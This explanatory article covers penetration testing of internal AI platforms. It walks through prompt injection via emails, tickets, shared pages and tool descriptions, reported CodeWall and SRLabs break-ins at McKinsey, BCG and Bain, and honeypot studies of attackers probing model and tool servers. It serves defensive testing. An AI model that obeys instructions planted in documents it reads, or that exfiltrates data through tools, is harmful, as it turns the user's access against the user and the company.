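# Penetration testing of internal enterprise AI platforms: prompt injection, session leakage and vendor isolation

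## What an internal AI platform is and what a penetration test does

An internal AI platform is an AI system that a company runs for its own staff. It consists of an interface (usually a chat window), one or more language models, a store of company data, tools the models can use, and the software that joins them. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within agreed limits, to find and report weaknesses. A company that tests its platform before launch wants to learn what an attacker could read, change or trigger through it.

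These platforms can be large. McKinsey, the consulting firm, launched one called Lilli in 2023, and the security firm CodeWall broke into it in February 2026. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes a system for more than 43,000 employees that handled over 500,000 prompts a month and searched more than 100,000 internal documents. Staff used Lilli to discuss strategy, client work and mergers, so its database of 46.5 million chat messages would tempt even an attacker with no interest in AI.

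Brackwater, a fictional insurer with 5,000 staff, has an internal AI assistant that offers chat, document search, file upload and a tool that sends email. The assistant uses three model vendors, A, B and C, through a single gateway. These vendors are outside companies that each run a model and receive the platform's prompts.

### One question, from sign-in to log

Ines, who handles claims at Brackwater, wants to know what the company agreed with a repair contractor about late work, and she wants the answer emailed to her manager. Her request passes through about ten parts of the platform. For each part, a tester asks what it holds and what it trusts. In security, one part trusts another when it acts on what the other sends without checking it. A trust boundary is a line where data or requests should be checked as they cross, because the two sides are not equally trusted.

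Ines signs in through the company's identity service, which holds the staff accounts and groups. The service gives her browser a token, a piece of data that proves who she is, and every later part of the platform should rely on it. A session is her signed-in interaction, including its messages, files and stored context. Session leakage is when data from her session reaches another user who has no right to it.

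The web interface runs in her browser, on her side of the first trust boundary. Even if it greys out a button, she can still send the request that button would send directly to the server. The interface also displays whatever the model writes, including links and images, unless the developers made it filter that text.

The application server receives requests through API endpoints, which are addresses that each accept one kind of request, such as "save this search" or "open this conversation". Staff never see these addresses, but anyone who can reach the server over the network can send requests to them, so each endpoint needs its own check of who sent the request. According to CodeWall, Lilli had more than 200 documented endpoints, and 22 of them required no sign-in.

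The application server has its own credentials for the database, the document index and the gateway. In Microsoft's reference design for enterprise chat, the web application authenticates to the AI agent service with the application's identity. The services behind the application can therefore identify it as the caller, but they can link the request to Ines only if the developers pass her identity along and the receiving service checks it.

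The server now assembles the model's input from the system prompt, the earlier messages in the conversation and Ines's question, in that order. The system prompt contains the platform's standing instructions to the model, which cover what the assistant is for, what it must refuse and which tools it has. The platform stores it in a file or a database, and anyone who can edit it there can change the assistant for all 5,000 staff at once.

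In retrieval, often called RAG, the platform searches company documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The search index holds copies of the documents, cut into chunks, and may hold far more than any one employee is allowed to read. It relies on the application to identify the user correctly. According to *AI security testing*, a guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, an open community of security specialists, a search component fails the test if it returns chunks the user may not see. This applies even if the model does not use them, because the data has already crossed the boundary. For Ines, the search finds the contract and an email from the contractor that a colleague filed beside it, so the model's input now contains text written by someone outside the company.

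The gateway holds the vendors' keys and decides which model receives each request. It relies on the application server to send only what Brackwater has approved for that vendor, and the vendors accept any request with a valid key. Vendor B receives Ines's entire request, which consists of the system prompt, earlier messages, the contract, the email and her question. Brackwater cannot see what happens to the text there, so it has to rely on its contract with the vendor. Vendor isolation means that data, credentials and instructions pass to or between vendors only by routes the company has approved.

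Vendor B's model returns an answer and a tool call, which is a structured request to send a given text to a given address. The model cannot send email itself, so the application server sends it with the server's own credentials. If the server carries out every call the model proposes, it trusts both the model and everyone whose text the model has read, including the contractor. The damage then depends on what those credentials give access to. SRLabs' *AI Security* says that an assistant usually inherits its identity from a service account that somebody set up in a hurry. Its example is a helpdesk assistant that needs to read only one user's ticket and the public help articles, but whose account can also read every ticket, read the internal wiki and call the user-administration system.

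Before the answer reaches Ines, the platform stores it. Microsoft's design saves the request, the response and a list of the sources consulted, so that users can resume a conversation later. If Ines reopens conversation 48210, the server should check that it is hers. Checking whether a user may see each record they request is called object-level authorisation. A server that checks only whether Ines has signed in will also show her 48211, which is someone else's conversation. The same fault can occur through the chat window, when a search or tool runs with the application's privileges and a suitably worded question retrieves another user's data. AppSec Labs, a firm that tests such applications, reports this finding more often than any other.

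The history database is also exposed to an older fault, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query many databases, and SQL injection happens when an application pastes a user's text into a query and the database runs part of that text as a command. The usual defence is to send the user's values separately from the command. According to CodeWall, Lilli's developers did this for the values but pasted the field names into the query, and the sender of a request can choose those too.

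Finally, the logs may copy much of this again for debugging, quality control and security. Developers and administrators who read the logs may have no right to open the contract itself. Microsoft warns of a similar problem in its management portal, which runs many actions under the service's identity, so employees with limited roles may see other people's chat threads. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes another case, in which a researcher found databases open to the public. The operator had logged every interaction, which made an ordinary misconfiguration much worse.

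### Four attackers

An outsider has no account and can attack the platform only if some part of it is reachable. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) says that internal applications might be less risky than public ones. That is a reasonable basis for ranking a long list of systems, but only if the platform is on the internal network as well as meant for internal users. CodeWall started with a domain name and no credentials, and says that its automated attacker could read and write Lilli's entire production database within two hours. SRLabs found an enterprise assistant on the open internet with a debugging mode switched on. From there, its testers reached administrative credentials and then the assistant's identity tokens without touching the model.

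An attacker with an ordinary employee's access is already past the sign-in page. This may be an employee curious about salaries or a stranger with that employee's password, and the platform cannot easily tell them apart. Only the checks after sign-in can stop this attacker, and the most important is object-level authorisation.

An attacker can target an internal AI platform without signing in, by putting instructions in an email, contract, support ticket or CV that the model reads. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Software Secured's *AI Pentesting Is Not Just Jailbreaking the Model* gives two examples from 2025. In EchoLeak, researchers showed that an email could manipulate Microsoft 365 Copilot into disclosing sensitive data without any action by the user. On the business platform ServiceNow, a user with few privileges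 could plant instructions in a ticket, which took effect when a more privileged user or agent processed it. The attacker can therefore be a stranger or a colleague, and in both cases the model follows the instructions with the access rights of the person whose assistant reads them.

A compromised or careless vendor has received the data legitimately. A careless one keeps prompts longer than it promised or lets too many of its staff read them. If someone breaks into vendor B, the intruder can read any of Brackwater's prompts that B has kept, without sending Brackwater any requests. Software suppliers pose a similar risk. Williams (2026) describes what happened to LiteLLM, a widely used program that routes requests to several model vendors and so tends to hold many keys. In March 2026 the security firm Endor Labs identified two malicious versions of LiteLLM on a public software repository,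 built to steal those keys.

### What a penetration test is, and what resembles it

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as a way to gain assurance in a system's security by trying to breach it with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. One definition in the *penetration testing* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, adds that most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. Such combinations matter a good deal for AI platforms. Suppose one Brackwater endpoint lists conversation numbers, which looks harmless, and another opens any conversation whose number the caller supplies, which looks hard to exploit if the numbers are long and random. An attacker who uses both can open every chat in the company.

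The word "authorised" excludes some well-known cases. CodeWall had no contract with McKinsey, and its software proposed the firm as a target, citing McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws. SRLabs's review was also unsolicited. Both used penetration testers' techniques, but neither had agreed a date or scope with the system's owner. The British government's guidance for its own digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, also requires explicit consent from any supplier whose software the test will cover. Brackwater would have to ask vendors A, B and C for consent before its testers examined anything on their side.

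Testers can start with different amounts of information about the system. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for companies that handle payment cards, distinguishes black-box tests, where the client provides no information, from white-box tests with full details and grey-box tests with some. It says black-box tests have little value for its purposes because they may take more time and money and give less accurate results. SRLabs uses all three approaches in turn, testing first as an ordinary user, then with knowledge of the prompt structure and tool connections, and finally with access to the code.

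Testers often use a canary to prove that data has crossed a boundary. A canary is a unique fake secret planted in one place, so its appearance or use elsewhere reveals a leak. For example, Brackwater's testers might put an invented claim number in a personnel folder that Ines cannot open. If the assistant ever gives her that number, it came from the folder. Canaries also let testers prove a leak without reading real colleagues' files.

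A vulnerability scan is cheaper than a penetration test. Automated tools look for known weaknesses and rank them, typically within minutes for each machine, while a penetration test may take days or weeks and tries to exploit what it finds. Young's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* points out that the two complement each other. CodeWall says that McKinsey's own scanners had found no issues in Lilli and that a common scanning tool, OWASP's ZAP, missed the SQL injection. CodeWall sells an alternative to such scanners, which is a reason for some caution about its claims, but scanners can be expected to miss some flaws regardless. When Ines opens conversation 48211, which belongs to someone else, the server's response is technically valid, and a scanner can't recognize the problem unless a person has told it that the conversation isn't hers.

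AI red teaming is harder to separate from penetration testing because people use the term loosely. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover a penetration test of Brackwater's assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* distinguishes red teaming, which targets the model's behaviour and outputs, from penetration testing, which targets networks, software and infrastructure. OWASP includes bias, toxic language and false statements in red teaming. AppSec Labs leaves harmful content to the model's provider and tests what the model can reach and with whose authority. But CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* notes that Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have also used the term for conventional security attacks.

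Some failures fall under both red teaming and penetration testing. Only red teaming covers an assistant that insults Ines, but if the assistant emails the contract to a stranger because of an instruction in a document, both the model's behaviour and the access controls have failed. A buyer therefore can't learn much from the label on a proposal. OffSec's *Why AI Pentesting Is the Wrong Term* complains that firms selling "AI pentesting" often just run a checklist of prompt injections against an isolated model. Brackwater should ask whether the testers will also attack the endpoints, the document index, the gateway and the email tool.

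A compliance audit checks whether a company meets written requirements. The auditor reads policies, inspects settings and asks for records, and Brackwater could have all of these in order while conversation 48211 stays open to everyone. A penetration test report can still serve as audit evidence, because the payment-card rules require a test at least once a year. NIST's guide to technical security testing (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) lists checking compliance among the uses of such testing.

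The NCSC compares a penetration test to a financial audit, in a passage that Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* repeats. The company's own staff should find flaws day to day, and the outside test checks whether they do. On that view, if testers find thirty basic flaws in Brackwater's platform a week before launch, Brackwater has to fix them, but the larger part of the job is working out why its own checks missed them.

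### The limit of the public record

Reports of tests done before launch are usually confidential. The British guidance calls for an outside test before a service enters public beta or uses real user data, and it restricts the report to the technical team, the service's owner and the senior managers who need to understand the risks. Private companies also have reason to restrict these reports, since an attacker could use them to exploit flaws that are not yet fixed.

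Most documented cases therefore concern platforms already in use. Lilli had been running for over two years when CodeWall got in. Because outside researchers rarely have an employee's account, the published cases probably over-represent flaws that a stranger can reach from the internet and under-represent what an ordinary employee could do. Many of the writers sell testing, and outsiders can seldom check the details. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall did not publish its exact attack requests. McKinsey said that it fixed the problems within hours and that an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

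Such cases also don't show how often these paths exist. SRLabs labels its own published example "One case, not a population" and says that a study of their frequency has not yet been done.

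## The attack surface and how testers map it

Brackwater's testers can attack only the parts of the platform they know about, so they start by listing its attack surface, which is every point where someone untrusted can put data into the system, take data out or change its behaviour. NIST's glossary similarly defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. The term is often used loosely, though. *Attack surface definitions*, a review of the literature, found that 71% of papers neither defined it nor cited a definition. In a company, the same looseness can lead someone to give the testers a list of servers instead.

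A list of servers is an asset list, which records what the company owns or runs. Brackwater's has one line for the application server, while its attack surface has a line for every endpoint on that server. The attack surface also includes the contractor's email, which Brackwater doesn't own and wouldn't put on an asset list. Conversely, a database that accepts connections only from the application server is a valuable asset, but a stranger can't connect to it directly.

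A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something they shouldn't be able to do. The sign-in page is part of the attack surface even if it has no flaws. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing count a system's attack opportunities instead of its bugs or vulnerability reports, reasoning that a more exposed system is a more likely target. By this metric, Brackwater can shrink its attack surface by deleting an unused endpoint, whether or not it had a flaw, but not by fixing a flaw. A bare count is crude, because one endpoint that opens any conversation matters more than fifty that return the canteen menu.

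### What a language model adds

Any text the model reads is an entry point for an attacker, because the model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text. A sentence in a contract, which an ordinary document store would only display, can therefore affect what the platform does next. So can an email from a contractor, or text that people don't usually think of as a document, such as a file name, a comment in a spreadsheet cell or an error message from a tool.

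The second addition is configuration. Any setting that shapes the model's answers is a target, including the system prompt, the list of folders that the search index covers and the gateway's rule for choosing a vendor. The descriptions that tell the model what each tool does are also targets, although a developer could easily mistake them for documentation. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) cites evaluations in which AI agents followed instructions planted in tool descriptions at substantial rates, and more capable models were more susceptible.

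### Five hard cases

Brackwater's travel policy is on a shared page that all 5,000 staff can edit. Testers treat those edits as untrusted because, as with the ServiceNow ticket, an instruction planted there takes on the access rights of whoever's assistant reads it. A trainee who plants one gains nothing when her own assistant reads it, but when the head of personnel asks about hotel rates, the instruction enters a session that can search salary files. The page is therefore part of the attack surface, while a private note that only the trainee's assistant reads is not, unless she pasted it from somewhere else.

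Anyone outside the company who knows Ines's email address can send her a calendar invitation, and many calendars show it before she accepts. The invitation becomes part of the attack surface when the assistant can read her calendar. Brackwater's assistant can't, so the invitation is harmless to the platform until someone adds a calendar connection for convenience. Zenity Labs, the research group of the security firm Zenity, reported in March 2026 that a single invitation could let an attacker take over a user's password vault through Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

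The system prompt is an asset, and its points of attack are the ways to change it: the administrators' editing page, every database account with write permission, the script that installs new releases, and any endpoint where SQL injection lets the sender write to the database. Testers may list the prompt only as an asset because users can't edit it from the chat window, but a single "system prompt" entry on the map leaves out all of these points of attack.

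The risk from a development copy of the platform depends on what it shares with production. Suppose Brackwater's developers filled their copy with last month's real conversations, gave it the production gateway's keys and skipped the company sign-in because only six people use it. An intruder could then read those conversations and run up charges with the vendors without touching the platform that staff use. If the copy had invented data, its own keys and no route into production, it would still have an attack surface, but a break-in would do Brackwater little harm.

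Finally, suppose a claims handler named Tom pastes medical reports into a free chatbot to summarise them. The chatbot is part of the company's attack surface, because data leaves through it, but not part of the platform's, because it lies outside the platform's boundary. It would become part of the platform's too if Tom installed a browser extension that read the assistant's pages, or wrote a script that used his sign-in token. The testers and Brackwater have to agree on which boundary they mean before they start, or each will assume that the other is covering Tom's use of the chatbot.

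### Finding the points

Testers begin with what an outsider can see. Public certificate logs list the host names a company has obtained certificates for, so a name like "assistant-dev" may turn up before the testers send Brackwater any requests. They then open the sign-in page and read the code it loads into the browser. That code contains the addresses of the endpoints it calls, sometimes including those used by administrator screens that ordinary users never see. If the developers left the API documentation open, it lists the remaining endpoints and the fields each one accepts.

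Testers also look for model servers that should not be reachable. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) suggests checking from outside the company's network by requesting the two standard addresses where such servers list their models. If a server answers without requiring a sign-in, strangers can use the model. The paper also recommends checking that the web server does not serve the settings files that AI coding assistants leave in project folders, since these can hold keys. In spring 2026, Bruneau, who writes for the same security centre, recorded strangers requesting token and secrets files of this kind.

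Exposure like this often comes from routine installation. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that much AI serving software assumes a trusted network and relies on whoever installs it to isolate it. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, accepts only local connections by default, but its documented setup for several users makes it listen on every network interface. A Brackwater developer could follow the manual correctly and still put a test model on the internet if no firewall blocked access. The same paper cites a study that found missing authentication was widespread among 320,102 publicly reachable model services.

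Tool servers increase the potential harm of an attack because they connect a model to data it can read and actions it can take. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* warns that organisations seem to be deploying these servers faster than they are learning to secure them. An open server is very useful to a tester because a caller can request a list of its tools.

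The testers next sign in and explore the platform. OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* recommends scanning an application first, then checking the results by walking through the application's main uses and following the data. At Brackwater the testers would ask a question, upload a file, email an answer and reopen an old conversation, first as a claims handler, then as a manager, a personnel officer and an administrator. A proxy, a program that sits between browser and server, records every request. Comparing the recordings shows which requests only an administrator's screen sends, so the testers can later try them from Ines's account.

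Testers should also run the same search under every role and note which documents come back. Asking the assistant what tools it has gives them a useful lead, but they need to check the answer against the configuration because models leave tools out and occasionally invent them.

Configuration and code reveal parts of the attack surface that testers rarely reach by clicking through the interface. For example, the gateway may use vendor C only when vendor B is down, so a week of normal use would never send C a prompt. A nightly job may copy the claims mailbox into the search index, which would explain how the contractor's email ended up beside the contract. Code also reveals endpoints left over from a pilot, and configuration shows what each service account is allowed to do. Neither proves what is running, because someone may have changed a setting by hand since the last release.

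The testers use outbound traffic for that. Before a server contacts another by name, it normally looks the name up in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the company can log these lookups. The platform's servers should be contacting vendors A, B and C, the mail service and a short list of others. A lookup for a fourth model vendor would need explaining. The log records the name and the time but not what the server sent, so the testers would go back to the code or the gateway's records to find out. They should also let the logging run long enough to catch monthly jobs.

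### Why inventories miss unapproved AI

These logs are also one of the few ways to find Tom's chatbot. Cobalt, a penetration testing firm, found unapproved AI use behind 44% of the confirmed AI incidents in its 2026 report, ahead of prompt injection. In Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products*, Cobalt's Joe Brinkley explains that ordinary inventories look for company infrastructure such as managed servers and assigned network addresses. Unapproved AI usually has neither. It is a browser extension, or a script that sends text to a vendor over the same encrypted connections as any website, so it looks like web browsing in a network scan. When Tom pastes a medical report into his chatbot, no new server appears on Brackwater's network, and there may be no invoice either.

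Brinkley says that companies with mature programmes monitor behaviour instead. They inspect web traffic for unauthorised calls to AI services, check staff computers for unvetted browser plugins, and search DNS logs for connections to newly set up AI infrastructure. Each method has limits. Inspecting encrypted traffic means decrypting it at a company proxy, which staff may reasonably dislike. DNS logs can show that an employee's computer contacted a chatbot, but not whether the employee pasted in a medical report or asked for a recipe. None of the three methods covers a personal phone on its own connection. Testers working from outside can see even less. Hammouchi and Lenzini note that finding unapproved tool servers takes an active search inside the company's network, because traffic arriving from the internet doesn't reveal them.

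### From text to tools

The testers then link each source of text to the tools and data it could influence once the model reads it, so that Brackwater can see which of the listed points to worry about. Part of the map for Brackwater might look like this.

| Text the model reads | Who can write it | What it could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's chat message | Ines, or anyone using her account | Her document search, email in her name |
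| A file she uploads | Its author, often a customer | Her search and email, plus the index if the platform keeps uploads |
| The contractor's email, found by search | Anyone who can write to the claims mailbox | The search and email of every employee whose question retrieves it |
| The shared travel policy | Any of 5,000 staff | The search and email of every employee who asks about travel |
| The description of the email tool | Developers, or the tool's supplier | When the model sends email, to whom and with what text |
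| The system prompt | Prompt administrators, or anyone with write access to its database | Every answer and every tool call, for all staff |

The programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which Hammouchi and Lenzini use to frame their work, gives one way to rank the rows. An attack through an AI agent needs untrusted instructions, access to sensitive data and a way to send that data out, all at once. The contractor's email meets all three conditions because a stranger writes it, the model reads it beside a confidential contract, and the email tool can send text to an outside address. If Brackwater restricted that tool to internal addresses, this route would close, but the testers would still have to check whether the chat window loads images or links from other sites.

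Text from one row can also reach another. If the platform keeps uploads in the shared index, a customer's file that Ines uploads can later come up in a colleague's search. If the nightly job indexes a mailbox that receives the assistant's emails, the assistant can take in its own output. The testers therefore follow every row to the places where the platform stores text, add a row for each place they had missed, and repeat until they find no more. The finished map shows where text could influence the model. Testers still need to check whether the model would follow an instruction from a given source, and the result may change with the next model.

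### What real attackers look for

A honeypot is a decoy system with no real use, so anyone who contacts it is there by mistake, scanning or attacking. Several groups have put decoy AI services on the internet and recorded how strangers search for systems they can reach from outside.

The best-known scans ran from 28 December 2025 into January 2026. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports that two network addresses spent eleven days probing at least 73 model endpoints on decoys that imitated Ollama. The operators were apparently looking for misconfigured proxies that would give them free access to paid models. Their most common prompt was "hi", closely followed by a question about the number of US states. They probably chose such bland prompts to learn which model answered without setting off an alarm. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*,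 found the same question in a separate set of honeypot logs and thought the senders wanted to use open models, not necessarily exploit them.

Those two addresses account for 80,469 (88%) of the 91,403 sessions GreyNoise recorded between October and January, so the total mostly reflects the persistence of two machines and is a poor guide to the number of attackers. GreyNoise judged the operator to be a professional because both addresses had a long record of exploiting other flaws. It attributed a second campaign, which tried to make servers connect to outside addresses, most likely to security researchers or bounty hunters.

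Zenity placed decoys for four AI products with several cloud providers. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports that between 22 February and 3 June 2026 the decoys received about 60,000 requests that checked whether a service was running or which version it ran, and about 31,000 that read its list of models. Visitors typically made these requests in that order, and some then tested what the model could do, for instance by asking for its system prompt or a list of files. The requests came from more than 1,400 addresses, but a few of these sent much of the traffic. One sent "Hi" to eight models 2,619 times each. Zenity acknowledges that benign researchers send the same requests, but argues that the activity was malicious because of its volume and because other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses.

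Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports "nearly 10,000 attack attempts" on the firm's decoys, a total that presumably excludes most of this scouting. Some intruders wanted computing power more than data. One used a decoy's model to run an autonomous hacking agent against a French online shop, and others used the decoys as free AI for their own work. A model server that holds no company documents can therefore still cause trouble for Brackwater, because someone else's attack may appear to come from it.

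Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers a wider range of decoys, including gateways, agent-building tools and a database for document search. Wiz, a cloud security firm, found attackers exploiting tool servers, injecting prompts and, once inside, searching for AI-specific secrets such as a gateway's master key. In the prompt attacks, the sender could not see the result, so the injected text told the agent to run a command that would look up a name on a domain the attacker controlled. If the lookup arrived, the attacker knew the agent had run the command. Testers can use the same method harmlessly. Wiz does not say how many of these attacks it saw. It also did not capture the original prompt, so the one it prints is a reconstruction from the commands that ran.

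Two academic projects give more careful counts. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days, using four decoys, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. About 79% only gathered information about the service or its models. The rest included attempts to read password files, install cryptocurrency miners and extract earlier users' prompts. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a broader set of decoys on one server for eight weeks and recorded 24,192 requests; 71% of the addresses sent only one. Three addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program built to collect cloud and AI credentials. The program would have returned the credentials in the reply to the attacker's request, so someone watching only for unusual outbound connections would miss them. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe their deployment as a check that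 the system works, and decline to generalise from a single server.

Interest in tool servers may have grown quickly. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) quotes GreyNoise as having found no MCP-specific attacks by that November. In July 2026 Santander Pelaez examined 14 days of logs from one small web host that ran no AI services, and found 49 addresses sending it correctly formed MCP greetings. Results from decoys and an ordinary web host aren't directly comparable, but the second result alone is enough reason for Brackwater to check its own hosts for open tool servers, which obscurity won't protect.

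These studies offer as little about the rest of Brackwater's map as the published break-ins do, because the decoys had no staff, shared documents or claims mailbox. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, as one would expect from a decoy that doesn't read email.

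## Ordinary software flaws around the model

In 2026, two security firms reported breaking into four AI platforms that, unlike the decoys, were in real use. They did not need to trick the model in any of the four cases. CodeWall attacked the platforms of McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain with an AI agent, a program that uses a model to choose and carry out its own steps. SRLabs broke into the platform of a company it did not name, without using an agent.

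### McKinsey's Lilli

On 28 February, CodeWall's agent found Lilli's API documentation on the open internet and began trying the endpoints that required no sign-in. One of them saved users' searches to the database. It accepted requests in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values, such as the field "query" with the value "late repairs". The database's error messages repeated the agent's field names word for word, a sign that the names, unlike the values, had become part of the SQL command. The agent made fifteen attempts, learning more about the command from each error message, until it received real employee data.

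D'Angelo points out that the usual defence against SQL injection does not protect the names of tables and columns. Developers have to check those names against a fixed list and reject any that aren't on it. Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (2026), adds that most testing tools focus on values, so many assessments could miss this flaw. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's outside penetration testers had missed it, and that his agent's attack cost $20 in model fees.

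The agent combined the injection with missing object-level authorisation to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall also counted 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 3.68 million document chunks from the search index and 95 model configurations. The system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says that anyone using the flaw could have rewritten them, though it does not report changing any. Outsiders can't easily judge this claim, because whether an injected command can write to another table depends on the database software and the application account's permissions.

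McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability but did not confirm CodeWall's counts or mention the prompts. It found no unauthorised access to client data or confidential client information, which leaves open whether the agent read employees' records, as CodeWall says it did. CyberMaterial's *McKinsey fixes AI system after hack* cites sources close to the firm, who said the researcher may have seen file names but McKinsey kept the documents in a separate, secure location. CodeWall also mentions direct download addresses but does not say whether its agent downloaded anything from them.

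Kiledjian separates what an attacker could reach, what the attacker read and what the attacker copied out. This helps explain how CodeWall and McKinsey could both be right. An attacker can get a table's row count with one short database command, and so can count 46.5 million messages without reading any. Without CodeWall's attack requests or any screenshots, outsiders can't tell how much its agent read. Kiledjian also questions the two-hour claim, because extracting data through blind SQL injection is usually slow, although detailed error messages can speed it up.

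CodeWall launched in October with $4 million in new funding to sell AI hacking agents to companies, according to SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*. The article mentions all three consulting firms as demonstrations. CodeWall has a commercial interest, but McKinsey's confirmation is good evidence that the flaw existed.

### BCG's X Portal

CodeWall next looked for companies likely to have made similar mistakes. For BCG, it gave the agent only the company's name, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*. On 12 March the agent mapped thousands of BCG's web addresses and services, most of which led to sign-in pages or locked portals. One address belonged to X Portal, BCG's site for data and AI tools, where public documentation described 372 endpoints. A few required no sign-in, and one of these accepted SQL commands and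 returned the results.

BCG had built the endpoint to run whatever SQL the caller sent, so this was not SQL injection, and safer handling of field names would have made no difference. The tool was meant for analysts, but strangers could reach it too. It needed a sign-in check and probably had no reason to be on the internet.

The commands ran against a data warehouse, a large database for analysis, with 3.17 trillion rows. Much of this was commercially licensed data about people's jobs, pay and purchases. CodeWall also reports finding the identities of 399 BCG employees, matched to the consulting cases they worked on, and says the endpoint's service account could change data as well as read it. It also found an export setting that still pointed to a deleted Amazon storage container. Anyone who created a new container with the same name could have intercepted the exports.

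BCG read drafts of CodeWall's post over a week and gave feedback, but declined to comment in it. Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that the flaw affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data. That is hard to reconcile with CodeWall's description of named employees and licensed records, and CodeWall published no sample that would show which account is correct. CodeWall says that BCG took up to 48 hours to repair the flaw, while Rankiteo says it took hours. These accounts are easier to reconcile, because BCG made the repair on the same day that CodeWall sent its full evidence.

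X Portal also provides the weakest evidence about AI of the four cases. CodeWall reports no chat logs or system prompts there. The AI it mentions behind the endpoint is a trial in which a model researched and classified about 26,000 companies. The same open endpoint would have exposed nearly as much on a warehouse with no AI connection.

### Bain's Pyxis

Part of Bain's private equity practice uses Pyxis to assess companies before an investment, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026). The Pyxis chatbot answers questions about billions of consumer purchases, using data from an outside supplier.

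CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* says that the agent got in within 18 minutes, using a service account's username and password that it found in a JavaScript file the Pyxis website sends to every visitor's browser. Developers can't hide a password in browser code, because the browser has to receive the code before it can run it.

Once signed in, the agent saw only a dashboard, some reports and the chatbot. It then tried the endpoints behind them and found one that passed SQL to the production database and returned results inside error messages. The service account could read and write in 11 databases. CodeWall says these held 9,989 AI conversations, some with staff at Bain's clients. Employees of consumer food brands had asked about their rivals' customers and sales.

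An intruder could have kept access even if Bain had changed the leaked password. The platform's activity log held 36,869 complete sign-in tokens, each issued for a year and listed with an employee's email address. Anyone who copied a valid token could act as that employee without a password. CodeWall does not say how many were still valid. It also reports an endpoint that let the agent create accounts and edit Bain's staff directory in Okta, an identity service. An intruder could have used it to create an account and return after Bain closed the original route.

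CodeWall reported its findings to Bain on 17 March, five days after its agent started looking. CodeWall says Bain replaced the password the next day and finished the repairs on 19 March. AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, another summary of the Financial Times report, says Bain investigated with outside specialists, resolved the issue and added protections. Bain disagreed with CodeWall's account of the platform and the size of the problem. According to Rankiteo, Bain said Pyxis runs separately from its core client systems and does not store proprietary data.

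Bain could be right about that and the leak could still be serious, because a food company's questions about a rival may reveal its plans even if every figure in the answers came from an outside supplier. It is unclear from the public summaries which of CodeWall's technical findings Bain rejects, so CodeWall's account is the only evidence for the tokens and the directory access.

### The unnamed company

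*We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes SRLabs' review of a large company's AI assistant after the publicity about Lilli. Anyone on the internet could reach the assistant. As with Pyxis, the testers began by reading the code that the site sent to their browser. This code contained the address of the assistant's server, which is common and often harmless.

The server used Django, a popular web framework, and someone had left its debug mode on. In this mode, Django responds to errors with a detailed page meant for developers. The testers sent one malformed request without signing in, and the error page listed every endpoint, the system prompt and the server's environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. These included the administrator's username and password. The testers say the password was also on Wikipedia's list of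 the most common passwords.

With that password the testers opened the administration site, which did not require a second proof of identity. They could read every conversation and uploaded file, create or delete users, and change the assistant's instructions. The site also displayed sign-in tokens from Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity service, in readable form. One of these tokens allowed its holder to look up any user in the company's directory, which the testers confirmed with a single request that returned a full profile. The directory held millions of accounts, including those of former employees.

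SRLabs says the company has since fixed the problems. SRLabs did not name the company, so outsiders cannot ask it to confirm the account. The steps are believable because each uses a well-known feature or mistake. SRLabs sells this kind of testing and ends its post with an offer to help.

### What the AI layer changes

Changing a system prompt lets an attacker affect what staff do afterwards, whereas stealing a database gives them only a copy of its contents. Suppose someone with write access to Brackwater's prompts adds a false statement that the standard home policy excludes burst pipes. When Ines asks the assistant whether she can pay a claim for a burst pipe, she gets a confident, wrong answer, and so does every colleague who asks about pipes. The change doesn't appear in the developers' release history because they have released no new code, so Brackwater might not notice until customers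 complain.

Ordinary business software can have a similar weakness. For example, if Brackwater stored its claim limits in a database, an attacker could change those as well. But a system prompt is harder to check. A program can verify that a limit is a number within a sensible range, but a prompt is free text, and a harmful sentence may look much like a legitimate one. Changing the prompt also has a wider effect than changing a claim limit, because the prompt applies to every question rather than one decision.

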